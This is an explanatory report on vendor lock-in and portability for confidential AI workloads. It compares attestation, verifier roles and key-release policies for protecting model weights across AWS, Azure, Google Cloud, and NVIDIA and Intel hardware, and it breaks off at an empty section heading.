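# Vendor lock-in and portability of confidential AI workloads across CPUs, GPUs and clouds

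## Background: what a confidential AI workload depends on

Confidential computing protects data while software processes them on someone else's computer. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network link, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing on them, and whoever controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing runs the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter.

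Confidentiality matters to AI developers because a trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model without the developer's permission. Many developers rent their GPUs from cloud companies. They can keep the weights encrypted in storage and release the decryption key only after the rented machine has produced signed proof of its hardware and software, through a procedure called remote attestation. Under this arrangement, weight custody (who can decrypt the weights, on which machines and under whose control) depends on how good the proof is and who checks it.

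That proof depends on several companies. Chipmakers sign it, the cloud supplies some of the firmware it covers, a checking service verifies it, and a key service releases keys if it passes, mostly using their own formats and interfaces. A deployment built for one combination therefore rarely runs unchanged on another. Portability here means moving a confidential workload to another chip or cloud with equivalent guarantees and little rework. Keeping the guarantees is the hard part, since moving a model without the checks is quick.

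### The processors

Most current offerings protect a whole virtual machine (VM), one of many software-defined computers sharing a server. A VM that runs inside a TEE is a confidential VM. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) dates the shift to this design from enclaves that protected a single process to around 2019. Confidential VMs are attractive because an operating system and its applications can run inside them without changes.

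AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each VM's memory under a separate key, which a security processor on the chip manages. The third generation, SEV-SNP, adds defences against a host that tampers with memory mappings. Red Hat explains that it also lets a running VM request a signed report, whereas earlier generations left attestation to the host. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) give similar protection without a security processor. Intel's firmware runs in a special mode of the main CPU, and a small enclave signs the reports. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) partitions memory into "realms" under a firmware monitor. *SoK*, by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, maps out CCA's attestation evidence, which consists of two linked reports, one on the platform and one on the realm.

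Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its own system, Nitro, in which Amazon's hypervisor (the software that divides a server into VMs) isolates the enclaves. Amazon is then both hardware vendor and cloud operator, so *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) excludes Nitro from its comparison of Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, on the premise that a customer should not have to trust the operator. The comparison does include the SEV-SNP machines that AWS also rents out.

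NVIDIA's confidential GPUs can isolate their memory, encrypt traffic to and from a confidential VM, and sign a report about their state, but they do not replace the CPU's protection. An H100, the confidential GPU that both Azure and Google rent out, must be used with a confidential VM, so a deployment on H100s depends on both NVIDIA and the CPU's maker.

### One terabyte on Azure

Suppose a developer keeps 1 TB of encrypted weights on Microsoft's Azure cloud, runs them on confidential GPUs there, and wants to be able to move to Google Cloud or AWS because of prices, an outage or a security scare. Copying the weights is the easy part, since a 10 Gbit/s link can transfer them in about 13 minutes and they stay encrypted throughout.

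The developer plans to use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, which Azure offers only in separate machines. Microsoft's *Azure offerings* lists one confidential GPU size, which pairs the H100 with an AMD processor that uses SEV-SNP. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* describes improvements to the TDX line in November 2026, including faster storage and support for containers, but no GPU. Google offers the H100 with Intel TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. On Azure, the developer therefore has to run GPU work on machines with AMD processors and can use TDX only for work that needs no GPU. Moving the GPU work to Google would keep the H100 but change the CPU vendor from AMD to Intel.

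A single 1 TB model would need more than ten H100s, which have 80 or 94 GB of memory each depending on the version, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clusters of several confidential GPU machines. Smaller models that total 1 TB avoid this problem if each runs on its own machine. In both cases, the same chain of checks must pass before the file reaches the GPU.

### From storage to the GPU

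The chain starts at the disk. Encryption has to happen inside the VM, because a host that encrypts the data can also see it. Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks* describes a way to do this, which was in private preview in November 2026. The customer creates a key in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys), attaches a release policy to the key, and links the disk to the key. A developer could just as well encrypt the weight file directly, and the later steps would be much the same.

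Then the VM boots and the hardware measures it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. AMD's or Intel's hardware hashes the VM's virtual firmware before that firmware runs and fixes the value for the life of the VM. Components that load later, such as the bootloader and the kernel, share a small number of registers, and each one extends the value already there:

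$MR_{new} = \mathrm{hash}(MR_{old} \,\|\, \mathrm{hash}(\text{measured data}))$

The final register value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* warns that a routine software update or a change in that order changes the value, so rules tied to exact register values need constant upkeep.

The chip determines where the later measurements are stored. TDX keeps them in registers protected by Intel's module. With SEV-SNP on Google Cloud, AMD's processor holds only the launch measurement. Measurements of the bootloader, kernel and applications go into a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software security module that records what a VM booted. Google's hypervisor manages the vTPM, so SEV-SNP gives a customer who distrusts Google less assurance than TDX does on the same cloud.

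Next the VM requests evidence, a signed report of what it is and what it is running. The request can include a nonce, a one-off random number that stops anyone from replaying an old report. AMD's security processor signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to AMD, and Intel's certificates lead back to Intel in the same way. The key at the top of each chain is a root of trust, and every later check is valid only if that key is trustworthy. The GPU signs a separate report with a key whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root.

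A verifier compares this evidence with reference values, the measurements of approved firmware, drivers and software. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* describes a November 2026 demonstration on a preview machine with NVIDIA's Vera CPUs and four of its Rubin GPUs. A small local verifier checks the signatures, the responses to its challenges, and that the token describing the platform and the token describing the customer's software belong together. It also compares the GPUs' measurements with NVIDIA's known-good values and confirms that all four GPUs are in confidential mode. The software then loads a 397-billion-parameter model, with one worker on each GPU. In this design, both the CPU and the GPUs rely on NVIDIA's root certificate. On Azure's H100 machines, the same job involves two vendors, and the verifier ideally also needs proof that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine,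 a problem known as composite attestation.

The verifier issues a signed attestation result, usually as a token, and a key service compares the token with its release policy. In Microsoft's disk scheme, the VM needs both an authorised identity and an approved state. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* describes a plan for future confidential VMs in which the key is not released if the measured image differs from the one in the policy. If everything matches, the VM receives the key, software inside it decrypts the weights into protected memory, and the weights are sent to the GPU over an encrypted link.

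Attestation checks vary in how much they establish. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels of attestation: the physical chip, the platform firmware, the operating system's kernel, and the rest of the software up to the application. They find that deployed systems, in their most basic form, mainly cover the chip and the firmware, and only as they were at launch. A key service relying on this evidence could release the weights to a genuine AMD processor running an unmeasured inference server. A VM also cannot obtain its key if it cannot reach the verifier or the key service. In November 2026, Azure was previewing a partial remedy, which Microsoft calls local sealing, that lets a confidential VM restart during an outage without either service.

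### Who checks and who decides

The standard terms for these steps come from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier appraises its evidence, and the relying party acts on the attestation result. Endorsers, typically manufacturers, vouch for the hardware's ability to produce sound evidence, and reference value providers supply the known-good measurements. One of the document's use cases is a service that releases the key to a machine learning model once the device requesting it has passed attestation.

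In the developer's case, the attester is the VM with its GPU, the relying party is the key service, and the endorsers are AMD and NVIDIA. The chipmakers supply reference values for their own firmware, Microsoft for the virtual firmware, and the developer for the software image. Azure has one verifier, Azure Attestation, which Eisoldt and colleagues describe as optional and replaceable. Google Cloud customers can choose Google's own verifier, Intel's Trust Authority or one they have built themselves. The architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles, but a cloud provider that supplies the firmware, the reference values and the verifier is largely vouching for itself.

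Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the VM sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a token and presents that token to the key service. In the background-check model, the VM sends its raw evidence to the key service, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result.

The choice of route affects who picks the verifier. With a passport, both sides must agree on a verifier in advance, because the key service has to recognise the token. Google Cloud notes that with a background check, the relying party decides what evidence it requires and which verifier to use. A developer who controls the key service can therefore change verifiers without changing what the VM does. Birkholz and colleagues add that, in the passport model, standardising results matters more than standardising evidence, because only the verifier has to interpret the evidence, while any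 number of relying parties may have to read the result.

RFC 9334 is an informational document that leaves message formats to other specifications, so two products can both follow its architecture and still be unable to read each other's messages. Sardar and colleagues object that the RFC also omits local attestation, in which one component checks another on the same machine, and so cannot express Intel's mechanism, where the signing enclave first verifies a report locally.

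### Program, evidence, policy and keys

A move from Azure to Google or AWS involves four things, and they do not travel equally well.

The program is the easiest part to move. SEV-SNP and TDX both run ordinary Linux, and an inference server needs little or no rewriting for either. It still needs a suitable operating system and the right GPU drivers. For its H100 machines, Microsoft lists qualified images of only one version of Ubuntu, and Google's TDX machines require particular kernel settings.

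Evidence changes with the chip, and it also changes between clouds that use the same chip. Eisoldt and colleagues found three different arrangements for SEV-SNP in early 2025:

| Cloud | How the VM obtains AMD's report | Can the customer reproduce the firmware measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | From a vTPM, where Azure's own software stored it at boot | No, the code was closed |
| AWS | Directly from the processor | Yes, the firmware is open source |
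| Google Cloud | Directly from the processor | No, the customer can only compare it with Google's values |

Azure's intermediate software is a paravisor, which runs inside the confidential VM, beneath the customer's operating system. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that the measurements for the paravisor and for the VM itself cover different components, so a customer cannot match one set against the other. AWS ranks best in the table, but its advantage is limited to the firmware, because the attestation report does not cover the kernel and a closed AWS tool alters the customer's image before launch.

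Because of these differences, a policy rule written for one platform may not work on another. A rule for TDX may require certain values in Intel's run-time registers, which SEV-SNP lacks. The developer then has to work out what property the rule was meant to check, look for evidence of it on the new machine, and collect new reference values. Sometimes no equivalent evidence exists. On AWS, for example, measuring the kernel would mean relying on a vTPM that runs outside the confidential VM, under Amazon's control.

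The conditions for releasing a key are harder to move between clouds than the key itself, because each cloud's key service expresses them differently. Keys are small, and the developer could re-encrypt the weights under a new key at the destination.

Standardizing one of these four dependencies leaves the other three unchanged. If AMD and Intel adopted a single format for evidence, one parser could read both reports, but the measurements inside would still describe different firmware and need different reference values. If all verifiers issued the same kind of token, the key service would still have to decide whose signature to accept. A key service will not release a key to a container image just because the image runs on every cloud. A common interface for key services could even do harm on its own, because a developer could move a key to a new cloud before anyone had rebuilt the policy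 that protected it.

### Who should verify

Much of the disagreement about lock-in is over who should act as the verifier, and there are four main views. The first is that the cloud provider should, because it runs the machines and can connect attestation to its own key service. The second is that the chipmakers should, because they hold the root keys and know what their firmware should look like. The third is that any verifier should be accepted if it works with a common format, so that a relying party can replace one with another. The fourth is that the workload's owner should run the verifier, so that no supplier evaluates its own product.

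## The case for the cloud's own attestation and key service

If the cloud provider handles attestation, the developer deals with one supplier under one contract and does not have to run a separate verifier. The provider can also extend the service to AI chips that have no TEE and so produce no hardware evidence for anyone else to check.

### Amazon's no-access design

Among the large clouds, Amazon relies on this approach the most. Its Nitro System, which dates from 2017, moves networking and storage onto separate cards, leaves a small hypervisor on the main processor, and uses a security chip to block unauthorised firmware changes. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. The hypervisor has no shell or remote login, and the remaining administrative interfaces authenticate and log every request.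 Amazon has also written the restriction into its service terms, which makes it a contractual promise by a single company.

The protection applies to every Nitro-based machine and requires no changes to customers' code. AWS promises the same protection for data sent to a GPU or another machine-learning accelerator. A confidential GPU uses encryption to protect data from the host. On Nitro, the host is supposed to be unable to access the data at all, so an accelerator without a TEE gets the same protection as one with a TEE.

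In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, including machines with AI chips and GPUs (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers had no way to verify what software an instance was running. The customer builds an Attestable AMI, a disk image whose build process also produces reference values for its contents. NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM, records what the instance booted, and the hypervisor signs the record. A developer can build the image without any login access, so that even the developer's own administrators cannot reach the weights, and can then prove this to a partner.

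In 2026 Amazon added a mathematical proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to a VM's memory, processor state and devices. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes this formal verification, which covers every possible state and input of a model of the system, whereas tests cover only some. The proof shows that private data stay confidential and unaltered, that each verified call does what its specification requires, and that the code is free of runtime errors and unsafe memory accesses. Software checks the proof, which is 330,000 lines long according to Wilson.

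The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. So far it covers the calls that start, run and shut down a VM. Amazon offers the engine on instances with Graviton5, its own processor, so a developer whose GPU instances use another CPU gets the no-access design without the proof.

### Google's TPUs

The advantage of integration is clearest when a cloud designs its own chips. Google uses its own AI accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on requests from users' devices. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened TPU platform with protection "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a shell on the machines, only attested software runs on them, and Google's Titan security chip is the root of trust. The servers that pass requests to the TPUs run in SEV-SNP confidential VMs.

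The service has its own form of key release. A user's device encrypts its request to a public key it already knows. Google's internal key service, Keystore, holds the private key and uses it only for a front-end server that presents a token from Borg Prime, the central orchestrator of Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation against internal reference values. Google owns every system involved in this decision. It says a later release will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

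Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The review, reported in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), took 100 person-days and did not cover the underlying AMD platform. Timing patterns in the relay that hides users' IP addresses might reveal who sent a request, though the reviewers thought this hard to exploit. They also found that parts of the system could be overloaded and that a session protocol does not verify a full transcript of its own messages. They rated both as low risks. A smaller finding was that one function in the session library reports success if no attestation result has succeeded. The reviewers did not expect this to happen in normal use, but recommended that the function fail instead.

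The reviewers judged that users are well protected from rogue insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server. They consider this unavoidable because inference has to run on unencrypted data, and whoever designs the chip could build in a hidden way to copy it. Cryptographic methods that keep the data encrypted can so far handle only far smaller computations. Google both designs and operates TPUs. The review is about users' data, and Private AI Compute runs Google's own models, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a TPU would protect another developer's weights.

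### How a measurement unlocks a key

For customers' own workloads, all three clouds can tie a key to a measurement. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, protects the data key with a second key in the cloud's key service, and sets conditions for using that second key. The clouds differ in who checks the conditions and what the VM receives.

On AWS, the Key Management Service (KMS) verifies the attestation itself. The developer copies the reference values from the image build into the key's policy. AWS recommends conditions on two NitroTPM registers, PCR4 and PCR12, for a standard boot, or on PCR7 if the machine uses Secure Boot. The instance then generates a key pair, obtains a signed attestation document containing the public key, and sends the document to KMS with the encrypted data key. KMS checks that the document is genuine and compares its registers with the policy. If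 they match, KMS decrypts the data key and, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains, encrypts the reply with the public key from the document, so that only the instance's private key can decrypt it.

Azure divides the work between two services, in a procedure Microsoft calls Secure Key Release. Software in the VM sends AMD's report and the boot measurements to Azure Attestation. That service returns a token, valid for eight hours, that contains claims (named statements about the machine). The VM passes the token to Azure Key Vault, along with proof of its Azure identity. According to Microsoft, Key Vault checks that the token's issuer is the authority named in the release policy and that the claims have the required values. If so, it releases the protected key itself, encrypted to a temporary key that belongs to the VM's vTPM.

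Google controls access to keys through its identity system. A developer can run a container in Confidential Space, Google's hardened environment for confidential VMs. Google Cloud Attestation checks the VM's evidence using endorsements from the chipmakers and, as Google Cloud notes, reference values and policies that Google maintains. The token it issues goes to a workload identity pool, which gives the workload an identity if the token's claims meet the developer's conditions. The developer has given this identity permission to decrypt with a key in Cloud KMS. Cloud KMS therefore only has to check that the caller is authorised, and never handles the evidence.

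This makes the token valuable. AWS and Azure encrypt their replies to a key in the attested machine, so a stolen attestation document or token is of little use alone. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a second NCC Group review, considers an attacker who copies a token out of a debug version of Confidential Space and presents it from another workload. In the setup reviewed, the token gave access to data on AWS, but a workload identity pool also relies on a token that the workload presents.

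### One rule on three clouds

Suppose the developer wants a rule that releases the key only to image M with debugging off. The table gives the nearest equivalent on each cloud, using the register names from AWS, the claims in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* and sample token, and the conditions in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*.

| | AWS, EC2 instance | Azure, confidential container | Google Cloud, Confidential Space |
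|---|---|---|---|
| Image M | `NitroTPMPCR4` and `NitroTPMPCR12` equal the values from the image build | `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` equals the hash of the container policy | `image_digest` equals the container's digest |
| Debugging off | No separate condition; M must contain no debugging or login access | `x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable` equals false | `dbgstat` equals `disabled-since-boot`, and the image is marked `STABLE` |
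| Who signs | The Nitro hypervisor | The Azure Attestation address named in the policy | Google Cloud Attestation |
| What the VM gets | The data key, encrypted to the instance's key | The protected key, encrypted to a key inside the VM | Permission to decrypt with Cloud KMS |

The three versions check different things. On AWS, M is a complete disk image, including the operating system. On Azure, the hash covers a policy that specifies which containers may run and how. On Google, it covers one container, and Google vouches for the operating system underneath. The meaning of "debugging off" varies even more. Azure's claim concerns whether the host may use the processor's debugging functions on the VM. Google's condition distinguishes the production version of Confidential Space from a debug version that allows remote login. On an EC2 instance, the developer has to remove debugging tools when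 building the image, and the measurement then shows that nobody has put them back.

Nitro Enclaves, the isolated compartments that AWS offers within an instance, handle debugging differently again. An enclave in debug mode reports zeros for the registers that describe its image, according to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*. A rule that requires M's hash therefore excludes enclaves in debug mode without a separate debug check.

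The Azure column also leaves a problem for the developer, whose H100s come with whole VMs rather than containers. Microsoft's standard example for a VM requires only a genuine SEV-SNP processor and an "Azure-compliant" confidential VM. Any VM of that type would satisfy these attestation conditions, and only the separate check on its Azure identity would narrow down which VMs qualify. The sample token lists the boot registers that Azure Attestation examined but omits their values, and its launch measurement covers the virtual firmware rather than the developer's image. With those claims alone, the developer cannot write the condition "only image M". Microsoft plans to refuse keys to future confidential VMs with the wrong image, which would fill this gap.

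Google's version needs regular maintenance. Google supports a `STABLE` image for about six months and, from April 2027, will remove the label when that period ends. A rule that requires the label will then reject the old image, even if the workload hasn't changed. This is useful for security, but the developer has to keep updating the base image to retain access to the weights.

### What has to change on a move

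The measurements change first, because each cloud hashes something different. The developer can keep the same container, but has to put it into an Attestable AMI for AWS or write a container policy for Azure, and then record a new reference value. The developer has to repeat these steps for each new release of the inference software, on every cloud where it runs.

Claim names also change, sometimes within a single cloud. KMS identifies an enclave's image with `ImageSha384`, which AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* equates with PCR0. For an EC2 instance, the condition keys have the prefix `NitroTPMPCR`, and PCR0 does not identify an image. Microsoft's examples are also inconsistent. One VM policy requires the value `sevsnpvm` in a top-level claim, but it would reject the sample token from Microsoft's walkthrough, which has `azurevm` there and `sevsnpvm` one level down.

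An error of this kind is safe, if annoying, because Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* treats a condition on a missing claim as unmet. Leaving out a condition is more dangerous. Pey and colleagues reviewed a deployment in which a workload on Google's cloud used a token from an outside verifier to reach encrypted data on AWS. They warned that a developer could easily forget to require the `STABLE` label in the AWS policy, which would let a debug image obtain the data. No existing control prevented this mistake, they said. Their warning supports the integrated design, since the error arises when one company's access rules depend on another company's claims. Anyone moving a workload can test for it by starting a debug image at the destination and confirming that it does not get the key.

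The accepted issuer has to change too. An Azure policy names an attestation address, and Microsoft's examples use different addresses for different regions, so even moving between Azure regions can require an edit. A Google policy relies on the verifier registered with the identity pool. AWS's own scheme offers no choice of issuer, because KMS has built-in support only for documents from Nitro enclaves and NitroTPM.

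A cloud's attestation and key services can sometimes be used with services from elsewhere. Key Vault can accept tokens from another verifier if they have the structure it expects and the verifier's certificates lead back to DigiCert, the only public certificate authority that Microsoft listed for the purpose. The deployment that Pey and colleagues reviewed shows that AWS's identity system can also accept outside attestation tokens. A developer moving computation from AWS to Google could therefore leave the key at AWS and change only the access rule. The workload would then depend on both clouds, which is a poor result if the developer moved because of an outage. A key service outside AWS can also use Amazon's attestation documents, but its operator has to write the code that reads and validates them.

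Finally, the key may be in the wrong form to move. Azure can release a key only if the developer created it as exportable, in a hardware security module and with a release policy attached. Microsoft's template offers RSA and elliptic-curve keys. On AWS, an attested machine receives the decrypted data key, but the KMS key that protects it stays in the service. In either case, it is simplest to move the data key. An approved machine at the old cloud obtains it and encrypts it under a new key at the destination, so the weight file does not need re-encrypting. This requires the old cloud's attestation and key services to be working, so a developer who wants to be able to leave during an outage has to make the second encrypted copy of the data key beforehand.

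### vTPM quotes and CPU-signed reports

A policy can also fail to carry over between two machines on the same cloud, because "attested" may refer to different signatures. Google offers confidential VMs with plain AMD SEV as well as SEV-SNP and TDX. With plain SEV, the AMD processor encrypts memory but plays no part in attestation. The VM's firmware measures itself, and Google's vTPM stores the result and signs it in a statement called a quote. A certificate from Google identifies the vTPM. Google Cloud calls this software attestation and says it controls both the firmware and the vTPM.

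A key-release rule that requires an SEV-SNP report signed by AMD's processor will reject every plain SEV machine, because plain SEV can't produce that report. Changing claim names can't fix this. If the developer relaxes the rule to accept a vTPM quote, SEV, SEV-SNP and TDX machines can all supply one, but releasing the key then depends on trusting Google's record of what booted.

Even the quotes differ between these technologies. Google recommends PCR0 as one of the more stable registers for a policy, and its value follows from three hashed records:

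$PCR_0 = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, H(v)) \,\|\, H(t)) \,\|\, H(s))$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $v$ is the firmware version, $t$ identifies the confidential computing technology and $s$ is a fixed separator. Since $t$ is 1 for SEV, 3 for TDX and 4 for SEV-SNP, each technology has a different PCR0 even with identical firmware. A developer who copies the expected PCR0 from a TDX machine to an SEV machine will lock the workload out.

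In August 2026, Google Cloud made the confidential version of its G4 machine generally available with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, an AMD EPYC "Turin" processor and plain SEV. A G4 therefore has a vTPM quote but no CPU-signed report, so it fails a rule requiring one. Google's older H100 machines pass that rule because they use TDX. The G4's GPU also has a confidential mode, but evidence about the GPU cannot show what the VM beside it booted. The G4 is a reasonable option for a developer who trusts Google, but a developer whose policy treats Google as a possible attacker should not release weights to it.

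On Azure's SEV-SNP machines, the vTPM runs inside the confidential VM, in Microsoft's paravisor, and AMD's signed report covers the paravisor at launch. A quote from that vTPM still depends on Microsoft's code, but a hardware signature backs it, unlike Google's SEV quotes and Amazon's NitroTPM documents.

### When the host vouches for itself

Critics of the integrated design object that the cloud is giving evidence about itself. The objection applies most directly to AWS, where the Nitro hypervisor signs the document the customer relies on. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that PCR0 and PCR1, which generally cover the early boot code Amazon controls, always hold constant values so that Amazon can update that code safely. A customer's key policy therefore cannot detect a change to that code. The attestation is good evidence about the customer's own image, but the customer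 needs some other reason to trust Amazon's part of the machine.

Amazon offers the design itself, the contract, the proof and a 2023 NCC Group review, which Wilson says affirmed all of its security claims. Saidi adds that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. This is more than most suppliers provide, but it is mainly evidence that the design is sound. A remote customer still cannot confirm that a particular host runs the reviewed code, because the hypervisor signs the only statement the customer receives. The contract covers a deliberate decision by Amazon to break the rules, but a legal claim cannot recover weights that have already leaked.

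Microsoft can point to the AMD or Intel signature beneath its own software and to the isolation of its key service. In Managed HSM, the stricter of its two key services, the code that handles a customer's keys runs in Intel SGX enclaves, an older kind of TEE that protects a single process. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, nobody associated with Azure can access the data inside. Microsoft has also begun using OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor, on its TDX machines. This partly answers the complaint by Eisoldt and colleagues that customers could not reproduce Azure's firmware measurements, but the announcement covers only TDX, and the developer's H100 machines use AMD processors.

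Google lets customers insist on TDX, which takes the hypervisor out of the measurements, and send the evidence to an outside verifier such as Intel's. Pey and colleagues reviewed a TDX deployment that used Intel's verifier and also kept the data on AWS, and concluded that together these measures remove the need to trust Google implicitly. Their conclusion does not extend to a developer who keeps the weights and keys with Google. Intel's service also downloads the reference values and policies for these machines from a store that Google runs and signs. In their threat model, they list a compromise of that store as a way to get altered firmware accepted. An outside verifier does make cheating harder, since someone has to tamper with the reference values as well as the machine, but Google still supplies both.

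How much this matters depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. The integrated services protect strongly against other tenants or a rogue administrator, and a small developer would struggle to build anything better. They protect much less against the cloud company itself, whether it acts by choice or under a government order. NCC Group's argument that this is unavoidable applies fully to TPUs, which Google both designs and operates. The argument is weaker for an NVIDIA GPU beside an AMD or Intel CPU, because the companies that design those chips do not run the data centre.

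### GPU claims in key policies

Cloud key services differ in how well they cover GPUs. The sample Azure token has no GPU claims, so a developer who relies on a token like it has to check the H100 with separate software before sending it any weights. Google's Confidential Space includes GPU claims in its token. A policy can specify the GPU model and require `cc_mode` to be `ON`, which excludes a development mode that looks the same to software but disables the GPU's protections. The developer should add the `cc_mode` condition to the rule for image M, because the container's digest does not indicate the GPU's mode. However, Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine, and the claims arrive in a token from the CPU's verifier rather than directly from NVIDIA.

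In issue 135 of NVIDIA's public nvtrust repository, *Enabling zero-trust GPU inference without host RAM exposure*, the user hixichen proposes that the key services of AWS, Google and Azure accept claims from NVIDIA's own attestation service as conditions in a key policy, much as AWS KMS accepts measurements from Nitro Enclaves. Without this, a developer has to run a broker that checks NVIDIA's token and then requests the key from the cloud, which adds another component that can fail or leak.

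The issue's author also asks for a smaller change that NVIDIA could make alone. NVIDIA publishes the keys that verify its tokens, but not the standard discovery file that cloud identity systems use to find them. The author argues that adding this file would remove the need for a broker. The file would not be enough for Azure Key Vault, which also requires a certificate that leads back to DigiCert and a claim containing an encryption key from the attested machine. The third request is for the GPU to generate its own key pair and decrypt the data key internally, so that neither the data key nor the unencrypted weights appear in the host's memory. The author was working on machines without a CPU TEE, where a privileged operator could read both. In March 2026 the issue had no assignee, label or linked pull request.

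Azure may get GPU claims another way. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, May 2026) is a draft that defines a single attestation result for a TDX machine on Azure and its NVIDIA GPUs.

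## The case for the chipmakers' attestation services

A chipmaker has most of what a verifier needs. It puts an identity key into each chip, signs the firmware, and is usually among the first to learn which firmware versions have security flaws. If the chipmaker also checks the evidence, the cloud company no longer certifies its own machines. Because a chip is the same in every data centre, one service can cover several clouds.

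Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, checks confidential VMs that use TDX, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks NVIDIA's GPUs. A developer who rents H100s needs to verify both the CPU and the GPU, so the case for using the chipmakers' services depends partly on how well two chipmakers' services work together.

### Intel's verifier on Google's cloud

In June 2026 Google announced the general release of Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier for Confidential Space. Lugani and Narjala (2026) argue in *Verifiable, private AI* that separating verification from the cloud provider gives customers more transparency and stronger assurance, because Intel checks the environment before any key reaches the workload. If an insider at Google made Google's verifier sign false tokens, a key service that accepts only Intel's tokens would reject them. However, Intel's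 service still depends on Google's store of reference values.

Some Google customers need an outside verifier simply because Google's own doesn't support their machines. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Google's verification service works only on machines with AMD SEV, at least for ordinary confidential VMs outside Confidential Space. Google's H100 machines use Intel TDX, so a developer who rents one as an ordinary confidential VM has to write a verifier or use someone else's. Intel's service can check both the TDX VM and the GPU.

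### How a VM checks an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its confidential GPUs work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details on an H100 by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. Attestation has five steps:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for its attestation key and one for an identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, so a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one.
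2. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU sends a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's boot firmware).
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for those two versions, checks the signatures on them, and compares the reported hashes with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
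5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The attestation key also adds some protection, because the GPU derives it from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. A GPU that boots different firmware therefore gets a different key.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can run only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues describe the last step as the user's choice. The two accounts are compatible if software inside the VM decides whether the check has passed. The switch then stops a well-behaved VM from sending weights to an unchecked GPU, but it provides no information to a key service outside the VM. That service needs a signed token, which NRAS can provide. The VM sends its GPU evidence to NRAS, which compares it with the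 manifests and returns the result.

### What carries over between clouds

NVIDIA's approach delivers much of the promised portability between clouds. Alibaba Cloud's tenants obtain the GPU's report through an attestation library and the GPU driver, the same route Gu and colleagues traced on their own server. Verda, a smaller cloud, rents three newer NVIDIA GPU models in confidential mode and has customers attest the CPU and GPU separately. A developer who moves H100 work from Azure to Google has to rewrite the CPU part of the check, because the processor changes from AMD to Intel, but can keep using NVIDIA's service for the GPU part.

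The attestation code also works across GPU generations. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single Blackwell GPU as identical to that for the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. The library, interfaces and token format are the same. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's goal is for existing application code to run unchanged in confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues say applications need no modification.

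The same attestation code can accept GPUs that offer different protection. Traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection, is unencrypted in an eight-GPU Hopper machine but encrypted on Blackwell. Both generations can pass the basic check, so a developer who splits a model across several GPUs and cares about this difference has to add a condition on the GPU model to the key policy.

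### The driver, the libraries and the approved versions

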